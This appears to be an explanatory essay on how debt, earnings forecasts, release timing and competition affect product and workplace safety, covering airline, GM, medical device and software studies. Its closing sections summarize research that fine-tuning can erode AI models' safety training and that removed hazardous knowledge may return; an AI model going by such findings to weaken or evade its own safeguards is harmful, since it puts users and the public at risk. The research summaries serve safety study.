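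Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios found in 2013 that airlines in financial distress mishandled more baggage and had fewer on-time arrivals, but that service improved again once an airline was in bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law lets a company stop paying many of its lenders while it reorganizes, so this fits the idea that upcoming payments cause much of the decline in service.

*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) reviews some evidence on airline accidents. Serious accidents were more likely at airlines with low operating margins. One study also found some evidence that leverage was linked to accidents, but only at airlines that owed more than they owned. If that is right, debt may do little harm to safety until a firm is close to failing.

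For their own study of worker injuries, Cohn and Wardlaw matched government injury records for individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 with the finances of the companies that owned them. An increase in leverage of one standard deviation, a typical-sized difference between firms, was associated with 5.6% more injuries the following year, and 6.5% more injuries that kept someone off work for at least a day.

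Debt and injuries might also be linked because heavy machinery both injures people and makes good collateral for loans. To reduce this problem, Cohn and Wardlaw compared each workplace with itself in other years. They also found that injuries followed increases in debt but did not precede them, which makes it less likely that injuries drove firms into debt. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this relationship disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself.

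They then studied three events that changed how much cash some companies had:

- In 2004 a temporary tax break let US companies bring foreign profits home cheaply.
- In 2007 and 2008 the financial crisis cut some companies' cash flow.
- Large swings in the oil price during the 2000s helped some companies and hurt others.

Injuries generally fell when companies gained cash and rose when they lost it, especially at companies with higher leverage. On average, a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would lower the injury rate by an estimated 8.4% to 11.9%.

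These three tests and the one based on debt due in the crisis come closest to showing that financial pressure causes harm. A hidden difference between the companies could explain any one of Cohn and Wardlaw's three results, but is less likely to explain all of them because the three events mostly affected different companies. The results also agree with the mining research, in which extra cash from an owner's other mines made a mine safer.

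A company that is short of cash may cut safety spending that would have paid for itself. Training and maintenance cost money now but reduce stoppages and lawsuits only gradually. Cohn and Wardlaw found that company value was 6.1% lower for each one-standard-deviation increase in the injury rate. They couldn't rule out other explanations, such as poor management both raising injuries and lowering value. But if injuries cost shareholders that much, companies under pressure were giving up larger gains later for smaller savings now, like the owners in the two-year example.

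An earlier study by Randall Filer and Devra Golbe found the opposite, that firms with more debt had fewer violations of workplace safety rules. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it did not compare the same firms over time. They add that a firm can cut safety spending in ways that hurt workers without breaking a rule. These are good reasons to give the study less weight, but its result has a possible explanation. The economist Michael Jensen argued that debt disciplines managers, and better-managed factories may be safer.

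*Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety gets worse after lenders intervene in a company that has broken a loan covenant, and attributes this to pressure to cut costs. Covenants are promises in many loan contracts, such as keeping debt below a certain multiple of earnings. Breaking one gives lenders the right to intervene, even if the company has never missed a payment. Earlier research had mostly found benefits from lenders' supervision, but those benefits evidently did not extend to the safety of ordinary employees.

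### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors seems to have cut corners because it was running out of money, although the details leave some doubt. Its faulty ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was moving, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Engineers had heard about cars stalling by 2005 and considered several fixes, but rejected them, partly because of cost. GM lost more than $10 billion in 2005.

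In 2014 GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He described a company under heavy pressure to control costs, where employees heard both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at stake and that cost was everything. But the engineers who turned down the fixes had classified the stalling as a customer convenience problem, and they weighed the cost of fixing it on that basis. They did not understand that the same fault would also disable the airbags.

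GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told employees that the inquiry had found no evidence that anyone had traded safety for lower costs. Cost pressure could still have mattered earlier, if it left engineers too little time to work out how a stall affected the airbags. The inquiry did not establish that this happened, or that a richer company would have caught the mistake.

Financial distress is an even worse explanation for the later delay. GM went bankrupt in June 2009, shed most of its debts, and made a profit every year from 2010 to 2013. It began failing to disclose the defect to the safety regulator in 2012. Habits from its years of financial trouble may have persisted, but a shortage of cash cannot have caused the delay.

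The bankruptcy had a clearer effect on the victims. In July 2009 a new company, also called General Motors, bought the old company's best assets "free and clear" of most claims against the old company. The new GM accepted responsibility for accidents after the sale, even in older cars. People hurt before the sale, and owners whose cars had lost value because of the defect, could claim only against what remained of the old company, which had far less money. They had no chance to object to these terms because they didn't yet know that the switch was faulty.

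After the recall, the new GM set up a compensation fund that paid for deaths and injuries from before and after the bankruptcy sale. In lawsuits, it used the terms of the sale as a defense, and in 2015 a bankruptcy judge largely agreed. A federal appeals court reversed much of that decision in 2016. It held that the old GM knew or should have known about the defect, and that the company had to notify affected owners before the bankruptcy court extinguished their claims. If the appeals court had considered only what the company actually knew, carmakers that investigated their cars less would have received more protection from bankruptcy.

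## Investor expectations and medical device recalls

General Motors was profitable when it first failed to disclose its ignition-switch defect, so a company can be slow about safety without being short of cash. Shareholders may also create pressure. Unlike lenders, they have no right to payment on a fixed date, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price hurts managers and sometimes the company.

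### How shareholders create pressure

Securities analysts research companies for investors and forecast how much each listed company will earn per share in the next quarter. Suppose analysts expect a company with 100 million shares to earn 50 cents a share this quarter, or $50 million, and it is on course for $49 million. Its managers could reach the forecast by cutting $1 million from product testing, but the cut would lead to an average of $3 million in repairs and claims over the next few years.

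The cut makes the company $2 million worse off, but investors can see this quarter's earnings and not the testing. If missing the forecast by one cent takes 5% off the share price, shareholders lose $150 million on paper. A chief executive who owns 1% of the shares loses $1.5 million of that in a day, while cutting the tests would eventually cost them $20,000.

Share prices can fall by much more than that. eBay's fell 22% when its fourth-quarter 2004 earnings came in one penny below the forecast, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). *The impacts of performance relative to analyst forecasts and analyst coverage* (Gentry, 2012) cites research that found missing forecasts also significantly affects whether top managers keep their jobs.

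A temporary fall in the share price matters little to a manager who will hold the shares for ten years, but more to one who plans to sell soon or could lose their job. It also matters to a company that has to sell new shares to pay for equipment. To raise $285 million, the company in the example would have to sell 9.5 million shares at $30 but 10 million at $28.50, which would leave existing owners with a smaller part of the business. Heavy capital spending can therefore make a company more sensitive to its share price even if it never borrows.

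Companies face pressure to cut spending to reach forecasts even if investors realize they do this. Investors would then assume that a company that narrowly missed its forecast had already cut everything it could and was in real trouble. They couldn't distinguish a company that missed because it had kept up its testing from one that was failing.

A promised launch date can have a similar effect. In the earlier release example, a firm with a delay cost of $8,000 a week tested for three weeks because the third week saved it $10,000. If its managers had told investors to expect the product after two weeks, and breaking that promise would cost the firm $5,000, the third week would cost $13,000 and the firm would skip it. The firm pays the $5,000 only once, and after missing the date it has no more reason to hurry than if it had made no promise. A promised date is therefore most likely to cut testing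 short when the tests need only a little more time.

### Injuries at firms that just meet forecasts

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether this kind of pressure affects workplace injuries. They matched injury records that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration collected from individual workplaces between 2002 and 2011 with the parent companies' finances. The matched data included more than 35,000 yearly records from 868 firms, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. They excluded financial firms and regulated industries.

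Caskey and Ozel sorted firms into four groups: those that beat the earnings forecast by more than two cents a share, those that met it or beat it by up to two cents, those that just missed it, and those that missed it by a lot. Firms in the second group are the most likely to have strained to reach the forecast. Their workplaces had a median of 4.24 injuries and illnesses a year per 100 employees, compared with 3.69 in the other groups. Caskey and Ozel put the difference at roughly 12%, with estimates ranging from 5% to 15% after they accounted for other differences between firms.

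The pattern across the four groups makes two other explanations less likely. If a lack of money caused the injuries, we would expect the most injuries at firms that missed the forecast by a lot. If busy factories caused them, we would expect the most at firms that beat the forecast comfortably. It is harder to rule out that some managers always control costs tightly, and so tend both to hit their targets and to run more dangerous workplaces.

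Among firms that barely reached the forecast, injuries were higher where output per employee was higher and where firms had made unusual cuts to discretionary spending. A 10% rise in output per employee was associated with about 1% more injuries. The spending measure is crude because companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so Caskey and Ozel used a much broader category.

The effect was weaker where injuries quickly became expensive for the firm. Among firms that just reached the forecast, injury rates were more than 6% lower where unions were strong, and 4.8% lower in states with high premiums for workers' injury insurance. Injury rates were also lower at firms that relied on government contracts, since governments often reject bidders with poor safety records.

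*Penny Wise and Pound Foolish* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on products. It identifies firms that seemed to have changed their operations, rather than just their accounting, to reach an earnings target. These firms were more likely to have a recall and had more of them. The link was stronger where managers had more to gain from hitting the target, and weaker at firms with powerful customers or good growth prospects. The growth result fits Klein and Leffler's reputation argument that a firm with large future profits has more to lose by selling bad goods. It also suggests that earnings pressure does not necessarily do the most damage at fast-growing companies.

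How a company pays its chief executive may also matter. A stock option is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. If that price is $50 and the shares rise to $70, the option is worth $20. If they fall to $30, it is worth nothing, but its holder loses no more than if they had fallen to $49. Someone paid in options therefore gains from risky decisions that go well and is partly shielded from those that go badly. *Throwing caution to the wind* (Gilroy, 2015) describes research by Adam Wowak, Michael Mannor and Kaitlin Wowak that linked option pay to more product safety problems. They studied food, beverage and medical device companies, according to the NC State ERM Initiative.

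Some evidence suggests that attention from investors can also protect workers. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (Bradley, Mao and Zhang, 2022) found fewer injuries at companies that more analysts followed, especially where the company's own oversight was weak. Managers at these companies also talked about safety more often on calls with investors. However, *Does Analyst Coverage Impede Long-Term Investments?* (Garel, Moussu and colleagues, 2021) found that companies with more analysts had fewer health and safety programs. Those programs partly aim to control healthcare spending, so they measure safety less directly than injuries do.

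UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study in which workplace safety improved during the two years after private-equity firms bought listed companies and took them off the stock market. This result is harder to reconcile with the research on debt, because buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have made safety worse. The companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts, which may have outweighed the effect of the debt, or the new owners may have wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer.

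### Recalls of AI-enabled medical devices

If pressure from shareholders leads to unsafe products, listed companies should have more recalls than similar private ones. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer et al., 2025) compared the two kinds of company using 950 devices that the FDA had cleared for sale. Nearly all had gone through the 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that its device is similar enough to one already on the market. It doesn't require tests on patients before release.

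By November 2024, companies had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%). Many of these had several recalls, and Lee and colleagues counted 182 recall events in total. Most of the events involved errors in diagnosis or measurement. The odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices as for private companies' (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 14.6). The interval is wide because few devices were recalled. A recall risk of roughly 2% for private companies' devices and 10% for public companies' would give about this odds ratio.

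Public companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recall events, or about ten times as many events per device as private companies. The odds ratio is a better measure because it counts each recalled device once, while a few devices with many recalls can inflate the number of events.

Tinglong Dai, one of the researchers, told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the team was surprised because they had thought public companies probably managed risk better. In their paper, the researchers say only that the difference "may reflect investor-driven pressure for faster launches" and call for further study.

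The timing of the recalls gives this idea some support. Of the 182 recall events, 43.4% came within a year of clearance, about double the rate reported for all 510(k) devices. That share could be somewhat inflated, since a device cleared in 2023 had no time to have a late recall. But recalls still clustered soon after release when Lee and colleagues estimated rates in a way that allows for this. About 3.4% of devices had a first recall in their first year, another 3.1% in the next two years combined, and another 1.7% in the two years after that. However, the most obvious defects in any new product tend to appear first, even if nobody rushed it. It would be stronger evidence if early recalls were especially common at public companies, but Lee and colleagues did not report this comparison.

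### Hardware and sales as other explanations

Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the device had a reported clinical validation, but not for whether it was pure software or also included hardware, such as a scanner or a pump. This matters because recall rates differ between the two types. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that, among 903 devices, companies had recalled 29 of the 239 that combined software with hardware (12.1%), but only 14 of the 664 that were software alone (2.1%).

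After adjusting for other characteristics, Ren and colleagues estimated a hazard ratio of 4.45 for combined devices (95% interval 1.92 to 10.66). By this estimate, a combined device that had not yet been recalled was, at any given time, 4.45 times as likely to be recalled soon as a similar software-only device. Ren and colleagues did not look at who owned the manufacturers, so neither study can separate the effect of ownership from that of hardware.

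| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Public company | Odds ratio 5.9 (2.4 to 14.6) | Not included |
| Hardware as well as software | Not included | Hazard ratio 4.45 (1.92 to 10.66) |
| Number of units sold | Not included | Not included |

By a rough calculation, hardware alone is unlikely to produce an odds ratio of 5.9. Suppose public companies also made 53% of the devices in Ren and colleagues' sample, and that ownership made no difference to recalls. In the extreme case, where public companies made all the combined devices, they would have recalled about 7.1% of their products and private companies 2.1%. The odds ratio would be about 3.5, which is well within Lee and colleagues' interval. If public companies made 80% of the combined devices, the ratio would be about 1.9.

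Differences in sales could explain much of the rest. If each unit in use has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing a certain defect, the chance that anyone notices the defect within a year is 1% for a company that has sold 100 units and 63% for one that has sold 10,000 units of an equally flawed device. Public companies accounted for 98.7% of the recalled units in Lee and colleagues' study, so their recalled devices evidently sold in much larger numbers. Their higher recall rates might then mean that they find more of their defects, which is good for safety.

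A device can also be recalled when its hardware works. In another sample, *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* attributes 75.2% of 113 recalls to software issues, which included lost scans, wrong doses and delays in starting the hardware. Combined devices may have more recalls partly because their software has more to control. Companies can also fix some faults in pure software with updates that they don't label as recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those fixes.

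Phillips and Sertsios (2017), in *Financing and New Product Decisions of Private and Publicly Traded Firms*, studied what happened when Medicare, the US public insurance program for older people, agreed to pay for a type of medical device. Listed companies then raised more money and introduced more new products than private ones. They might have been rushing, or might have found it easier to pay for development. Companies that chose to list were also more productive than similar private firms before they listed, so being listed doesn't explain every difference between the two groups.

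It is still reasonable to suspect that investor pressure influenced the public companies in Lee and colleagues' study, but the evidence is weak. A better test would compare the same manufacturers' recalls per unit sold, for similar devices, before and after they went public.

### What missing clinical studies add

Shareholder pressure might increase recalls by leading companies to skip clinical studies, which take time. Lee and colleagues found that devices without a reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (interval 1.6 to 4.7). Because they adjusted for validation, the figure of 5.9 for public companies excludes any extra recalls that came from skipping these studies. If pressure worked only in that way, there should have been no difference between public and private companies after the adjustment.

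Lee and colleagues also looked at how many of the recalled devices had no reported validation. The share was 96.9% at smaller public companies, 77.7% at established public ones and 40% at private ones. This could mean that smaller public companies, which may depend on selling more shares, are under the most pressure to launch. But the figure for private companies is based on only about 15 recall events. And because these percentages cover just recalled devices, they don't show how often each kind of company skips validation.

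Ren and colleagues' raw figures look similar to Lee's. Companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study, 7.2% of those with no information about one, and 2.6% of those with a study. The difference shrank in their full model, where missing information had a hazard ratio of 1.39 with an interval of 0.84 to 3.52. Since the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. They still list missing information among the most significant factors because they counted a factor as raising risk if their model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, a much looser standard than most medical research uses.

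For a typical combined device with no reported problems, the model predicts a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year if the device had a clinical study and 4.9% if it did not. The analysis may have understated this difference. Because the sample had only 43 recalled devices, it used a statistical technique that shrinks weak effects toward zero, to avoid mistaking chance patterns for real ones. It also adjusted for problems that users and manufacturers reported after release, which hides part of the harm if skipping a study leads to those problems.

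Devices without clinical studies probably do have more recalls, but Lee and colleagues' estimate of 2.8 may be too high because it does not account for hardware. Ren and colleagues' data do not provide independent confirmation, since both teams started from the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and many of the same devices must appear in both studies.

### Slow recalls and late reports

Investors may also affect what a company does once it knows about a defect, since the FDA leaves nearly all recall decisions to manufacturers.

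*CEO Stock Ownership, Recall Timing, and Stock Market Penalties* (Darby, Ketchen and colleagues, 2023) covers 2,144 recalls at 50 publicly traded medical device companies from 2002 to 2015. Companies whose chief executives owned more of the shares took longer to start a recall after learning of a defect, and the difference was larger for severe defects. In the Illinois News Bureau article *CEO stock ownership affects medical device recall timing*, Ujjal Kumar Mukherjee, one of the researchers, says that a 2% increase in the percentage of shares owned by the chief executive was associated with a 26-day delay.

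The delays seem to have cost these executives money. An extra three weeks nearly doubled the average fall in the share price attributable to the recall. The effect was clearest for severe defects and not significant for minor ones. Mukherjee concludes that "the waiting game doesn't ultimately work". But the study could include only defects that led to a recall, so it leaves out companies that waited and never had to recall the product. If a prompt recall costs shareholders $100 million and a late one $200 million, waiting costs them less on average if the chance of never having to recall the product is above 50%.

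Companies can also delay recalls for more innocent reasons. An experiment with managers in the industry, described by Today's Medical Developments (2018), found that some hesitate to recall a product until they clearly understand the root cause, which can reduce the cost of the recall. Complicated defects may therefore lead to slower recalls and also alarm investors more, even if the delay itself has little effect on the share price. This explains less well why companies whose chief executives own more shares are slower, unless those companies also tend to have more complicated defects. Darby and colleagues got consistent results when they compared similar companies and checked for reverse causality, but they had no natural experiment in which shareholdings changed by chance.

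Many manufacturers are also late in telling the FDA about adverse events, which are deaths, injuries or malfunctions linked to a device. The usual deadline is 30 days after the manufacturer learns of the event. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 4.43 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Of these, 71% arrived on time, 4.5% arrived after 31 to 180 days, and 9.1% arrived after more than 180 days. The late reports included 1,004 deaths and 198,051 injuries.

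BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, a press release about the study, says that manufacturers failed to submit over 1.2 million reports on time. That figure includes 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. About 600,000 reports were definitely late, which is 16% of those with usable dates. The late share was 22.4% for devices in the highest risk class and 6.9% for those in the lowest.

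More than half of the late reports came from three manufacturers and 13 devices. Everhart told AHCJ, an association of health journalists, that late reports also tended to arrive in bunches, which suggests that manufacturers had information and delayed reporting it, though "maybe not in a nefarious way". Becton Dickinson, which makes infusion pumps and was among the companies with the most late reports, said its reports came from a review of 2 million old service records after an inspection in March 2020. If so, the company had overlooked problems in its own records rather than hidden them.

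Everhart and colleagues could not determine why manufacturers reported adverse events late, and their results provide no direct evidence about investors. Late reports were concentrated in a few firms, which suggests that company-specific failures matter more than a pressure that all listed manufacturers share. The study is relevant here mainly to how we measure safety, because a researcher who counted adverse events soon after release would have missed many of them, especially for high-risk devices.

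### Whether recalls cost shareholders enough to deter them

Pressure from shareholders should favor safety if recalls cost them a lot. Thirumalai and Sinha (2011), in *Product Recalls in the Medical Device Industry*, expected large losses when they studied recalls from 2002 to 2005, but found no significant loss of share value overall. An insignificant result from four years of data doesn't prove that the losses were zero, though it resembles Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly's result for cars. The losses varied with a company's sales, growth prospects, range of products and mix of debt and shares.

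This is compatible with Darby and colleagues' finding that share prices fall further when a recall is delayed. Most recalls are for minor problems, and investors may ignore those but react strongly when a company is slow to handle a severe defect. A chief executive who owns many shares would then have little to fear from an ordinary recall but a lot to fear from announcing a serious one, which fits the longer delays for severe defects.

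A company deciding how long to test, however, doesn't yet know which defects it will miss. If the average recall costs shareholders little, they have little financial reason to ask for more testing, while a missed forecast costs them money immediately. Lawsuits and hospitals that switch suppliers might still make a company careful, but investors would expect to lose money from those too, and the share prices show little sign of that expectation.

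Thirumalai and Sinha also found that companies focused on research and development, with broad product ranges, were more likely to have recalls. Companies that had been through recalls before were less likely to have another. Thirumalai and Sinha interpret this as learning, and these companies may well have learned to make better devices, but we can't tell from recall counts alone whether some of them learned to avoid issuing recalls instead.

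## Early release and later repair in software

When General Motors recalled 2.6 million cars over its ignition switch, mechanics had to repair each car separately. A software company that finds a flaw can write one repair, called a patch, and copy it to every user for almost nothing. This makes testing before release less valuable, so a software company will often stop testing earlier than a carmaker would, even if a delay would cost them the same amount.

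### Why a large market favors early release

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006) modeled how a company with no competitors chooses when to release a program and how much to spend on patching it afterwards. If the company waits, it can remove more bugs, but it gives up sales in the meantime. A patch costs the same to write whether a thousand people install it or a million do.

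Suppose a company could release a program now or spend three more months removing bugs. Releasing now would bring in an extra $10 of profit per customer. Until a patch arrived, the bugs would cost the company $4 per customer in support calls and lost goodwill, leaving a gain of $6 per customer. The patch would cost $300,000 more than fixing the same bugs before release. The maker of a physical product would face the same choice, but it would have to repair each unit at a cost of $7.50.

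| Customers | Gain from early release before repairs | Software, after one patch | Physical product, after repairing every unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | $240,000 | −$60,000 | −$60,000 |
| 80,000 | $480,000 | +$180,000 | −$120,000 |
| 400,000 | $2,400,000 | +$2,100,000 | −$600,000 |

The software company should wait if it has fewer than 50,000 customers, and release now and patch later if it has more. The other manufacturer should wait however many customers it has, because its repair costs grow as fast as its gain from releasing early. Arora, Caulkins and Telang likewise found that market size affects quality for software but not for physical goods. They also found that, for comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

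The largest software companies therefore have the strongest reason to release early, even if they have no debt and own little equipment. Expensive equipment can strengthen that reason. If waiting also left computing capacity worth $2 per customer idle, the gain from early release would be $8 per customer, and the break-even point would fall to 37,500 customers.

In this model, a monopolist releases its software later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is because its high price keeps the market smaller than it would be if the program cost only as much as making a copy, which is almost nothing. Suppose that 40,000 people buy the program at the monopolist's price, and that another 40,000 would use it if it were nearly free and would each gain $3 from having it early. Early release would then be worth $360,000 in total, which is more than the patch costs. But the monopolist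 would earn only $240,000 of that from its own customers, which is less than the patch costs, so it delays the release.

This conclusion could change if bugs also harm people who don't use the program. If the bugs did $2 of harm to those people for each of the 80,000 users, the benefit of early release would fall to $200,000, and waiting would be better for society.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang's 2003 working version added a second company. In that model, the company whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and the company spends more on patches. Competition could therefore bring the release date closer to what is best for society, or push it too early.

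### Customers as testers

Customers also find bugs, and many programs now send a report to the company when they crash. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) cites a memo by Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer. He wrote that such reports had helped the company address 29% of the errors involving Windows XP and the programs running on it in one update. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was getting 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010.

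In August and Niculescu's model, the number of bugs found each week is a fraction θ of those not yet found. Before release, θ depends on the company's own testers. After release it is

θ = α × N × u

where N is the number of users, α is the share of them who send reports, and u is each one's contribution. Suppose that a program has 1,000 undiscovered bugs and that the company's testers find 5% of the remaining bugs each week, or 50 in the first week. If the company releases the program to 100,000 people, half of them send reports, and each has a 4 in a million chance per week of finding any given bug, then θ is 20% and they find about 200 in the first week.

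Each bug found this way has already affected a customer. It does less damage if someone finds it soon after release, while few people use the program, than if it remains until many do. August and Niculescu also found that a company should sometimes release later when its customers report more errors, because processing reports costs money and a company with poor development practices can expect a lot of them.

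*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024) describes a model by Jiang and colleagues in which releasing a program early can lead to fewer failures over its lifetime, even though more bugs remain on the first day, if the company keeps testing after release. An early release date is therefore not enough to show that a company cut a safety corner. We also need to know whether it kept looking for bugs.

### Software on the vendor's own servers

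A patch doesn't protect people who haven't installed it. Microsoft patched a flaw in Windows in March 2017. The WannaCry and Petya attacks used that flaw in May and June, disrupting English hospitals, Spanish telephone and energy companies, and ports in Mumbai and Los Angeles (Jo 2017, *The effect of competition intensity on software security*). *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) reports that an audit of one city's computer systems found 1,500 to 2,000 vulnerabilities, some almost a year old. Customers have to spend time installing a patch, even if copying it costs the vendor nothing.

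This problem mostly disappears if the vendor runs the software on its own servers and customers use it over the internet, because the vendor can update it for everyone at once. Customers usually pay a subscription instead of buying a permanent license. In *Comparison of Software Quality Under Perpetual Licensing and Software as a Service*, Choudhary (2007) expected this difference to affect how much vendors invest in quality. Most frontier AI models are sold as hosted services.

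*Patching the Cloud* (Choudhary and Zhang, 2015) uses a model to compare a vendor that hosts its software with one whose customers run it themselves. In the model, the hosting vendor releases its software earlier and with more defects, later patches a smaller proportion of those defects, and makes a larger profit. It does this even though it bears more of the cost when something goes wrong, which ought to make it more careful.

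The larger profit may help explain the earlier release, since a vendor that earns more from its software also loses more by delaying it. In the previous example of release timing, a firm that paid for 40% of the harm and lost $8,000 for each week of delay tested for three weeks. Suppose hosting raised its share of the harm to 60% but doubled its weekly loss from delay to $16,000. A third week of testing would then save it only $15,000, less than the delay would cost, so it would stop after two weeks.

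Hosting is not necessarily worse for society. Choudhary and Zhang found that a hosting vendor may leave *fewer* defects after patching than would be efficient, so it may fix some bugs that cost more to fix than they cost everyone else. But their model undermines the common reassurance that developers will test hosted AI models thoroughly because they have to deal with the failures themselves. A developer can bear most of the cost of its mistakes and still gain by releasing early.

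### Whether competition speeds up repairs

How quickly companies repair flawed software after release matters a lot, and competition might speed up or slow down those repairs. The two main studies both measure how long vendors take to issue a patch, but they reach different conclusions.

Several vendors often have the same flaw in their products, for instance because they use the same code. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) used this overlap in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* and found that a vendor's time to patch depends on how many direct rivals share the flaw and on how many vendors in other markets do.

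*Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (2005), an early version of the study, estimates that competition for customers, who can compare how quickly rival vendors respond, sped up patches by 52 days on average. The threat of disclosure sped them up by about 24 days. These estimates may have changed before publication. The disclosure threat arises because a vendor that patches a shared flaw reveals it to attackers, who can then use it against everyone who hasn't patched yet. The threat can come from any vendor with the same flaw, even one that sells a completely different product.

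The early version also found that vendors with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. This fits the idea that a patch is a fixed cost, which is easier to justify when more customers benefit.

Jo (2024), in *The Impact of Competition Intensity on Software Security*, studied web browsers and found that vendors patched faster when fewer companies held most of the market. The effect weakened when a vendor became too dominant. The 2017 version, which covers 586 flaws, estimated that a patch arrived about five days sooner with one fewer competitor, compared with an average patch time of 100 days.

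| | Arora and colleagues | Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Many different products | Web browsers, which are free |
| Period | 2000 to 2003 | 2009 to 2018 |
| Measure of competition | Number of vendors that share a flaw | Concentration of the browser market |
| Faster patching when | More vendors share the flaw | The market is more concentrated, up to a point |

Jo explains the browser result with a model in which companies compete for users only on security, not on price. If all browsers start out equally secure and users have no loyalty to any of them, a 1% improvement in security wins a company about 0.25 percentage points of the market when it has one rival, but only 0.11 points when it has seven, because it starts from a much smaller share. A company therefore gains more from improving security when it has fewer rivals, but one with no rivals would gain nothing, and one with many loyal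 users would gain little because they would stay anyway.

Both results can be true. A vendor might hurry because another vendor is about to reveal a shared flaw, whether it has two competitors or ten. It might also invest more in security overall when it has fewer competitors.

Jo's estimate is probably the less reliable of the two as evidence about competition. At any given time, every browser faced the same number of companies in the market, so the result depends on comparing earlier years with later ones. Jo allowed for a steady trend, but other changes over those years could still have affected patching. Three-quarters of the flaws in the 2017 data were in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, so the results may mostly reflect how Microsoft behaved.

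The 2017 version also found that patches arrived about 50 days sooner when researchers disclosed a flaw on schedule, ten times the effect of having one fewer competitor. Some of that difference may arise because quick patches lead to disclosure on schedule, since researchers often publish a flaw once the vendor has patched it.

Neither study measures how many flaws a product had when it was released. A company could patch quickly because it releases software early and relies on repairs, as the more valued company does in Arora, Caulkins and Telang's 2003 model. So these studies can't show whether competition leads companies to test less.

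### Where repair fails for AI models

A developer that hosts an AI model can update it for every customer at once, as with other hosted software. But a repair prevents only later harm. If a flaw would do $1,000 of damage a week for two years, fixing it after five weeks prevents about 95% of the damage. If someone uses the model in its first week to steal a hospital's patient records, fixing the model in the second week doesn't get the records back.

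Flaws in AI models can also be hard to catch before release because a model can respond differently each time it gets the same request. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) studied models after fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples. The researchers tested each model five times at every stage. In one example, a model refused a harmful request in one case and made racist comments about international students in another. The researchers conclude that evaluators need to repeat their safety tests. A developer in a hurry may test each request only once and leave its customers to discover the failures it missed.

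Repairing a model is also less precise than repairing ordinary software. A programmer can change the faulty lines of code, but retraining a model changes many of its weights, the numbers that determine its output, and can affect behavior that the developer didn't mean to change. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes fine-tuning three models on Dolly, a collection of ordinary, harmless instructions and answers. The models became substantially more harmful, with scores of 0.20 to 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1.

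A careful developer therefore has to test the whole model again after each repair. This makes repairs more expensive, but the cost still doesn't depend on the number of customers, so a developer with enough of them may still gain by releasing early. A developer in a hurry could also cut corners on the retesting, as well as on the testing before release.

Retraining may not fully remove a dangerous ability either. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), which includes experiments on making models forget hazardous biological knowledge, warns that such knowledge can return and that its results do not guarantee complete removal. Even a small amount of fine-tuning on harmful examples can substantially weaken safety training, according to earlier research summarized in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026).

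These experiments mostly tested whether later training undoes a model's safeguards, not whether a developer's own repair of a known flaw lasts. They also used models much smaller than frontier models. They are therefore limited evidence about hosted models that only the developer can retrain, but directly relevant to models with published weights.

Anyone can download published weights, keep a copy and fine-tune it. The developer can release a corrected version, but it can't make people switch to it or delete the copies they already have. A carmaker can at least write to the owners and offer a free repair.

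For these models, most of the safety work has to happen before release. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* offers some hope that such work can last. The researchers also fine-tuned pruned versions of the three models, which had some of their weights removed. After fine-tuning on Dolly, the pruned version of the smallest model, with 8 billion weights, scored 88% lower for harmfulness than the ordinary version. The reduction was 59% for the 14-billion-weight model and 32% for the 32-billion-weight model, so the protection may be weaker in larger models.

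## When competition lowers safety and when it raises it

Competition seemed to speed up security patches in one study and slow them down in another. The results may conflict because companies can compete over different things, such as price, quality that customers can see, or release date. Economists who model AI developers also reach opposite conclusions. Their models differ mainly in what the companies compete over and who gets hurt when something goes wrong.

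### Price and visible quality

Suppose a company sells 1,000 units a week and earns $4 on each after running costs. If it spent $1 more per unit on safety, it would earn $3 on each, and sales would have to rise by a third to keep profit the same. If a price war had already cut the margin to $1.50, the same spending would leave 50 cents per unit, and sales would have to triple.

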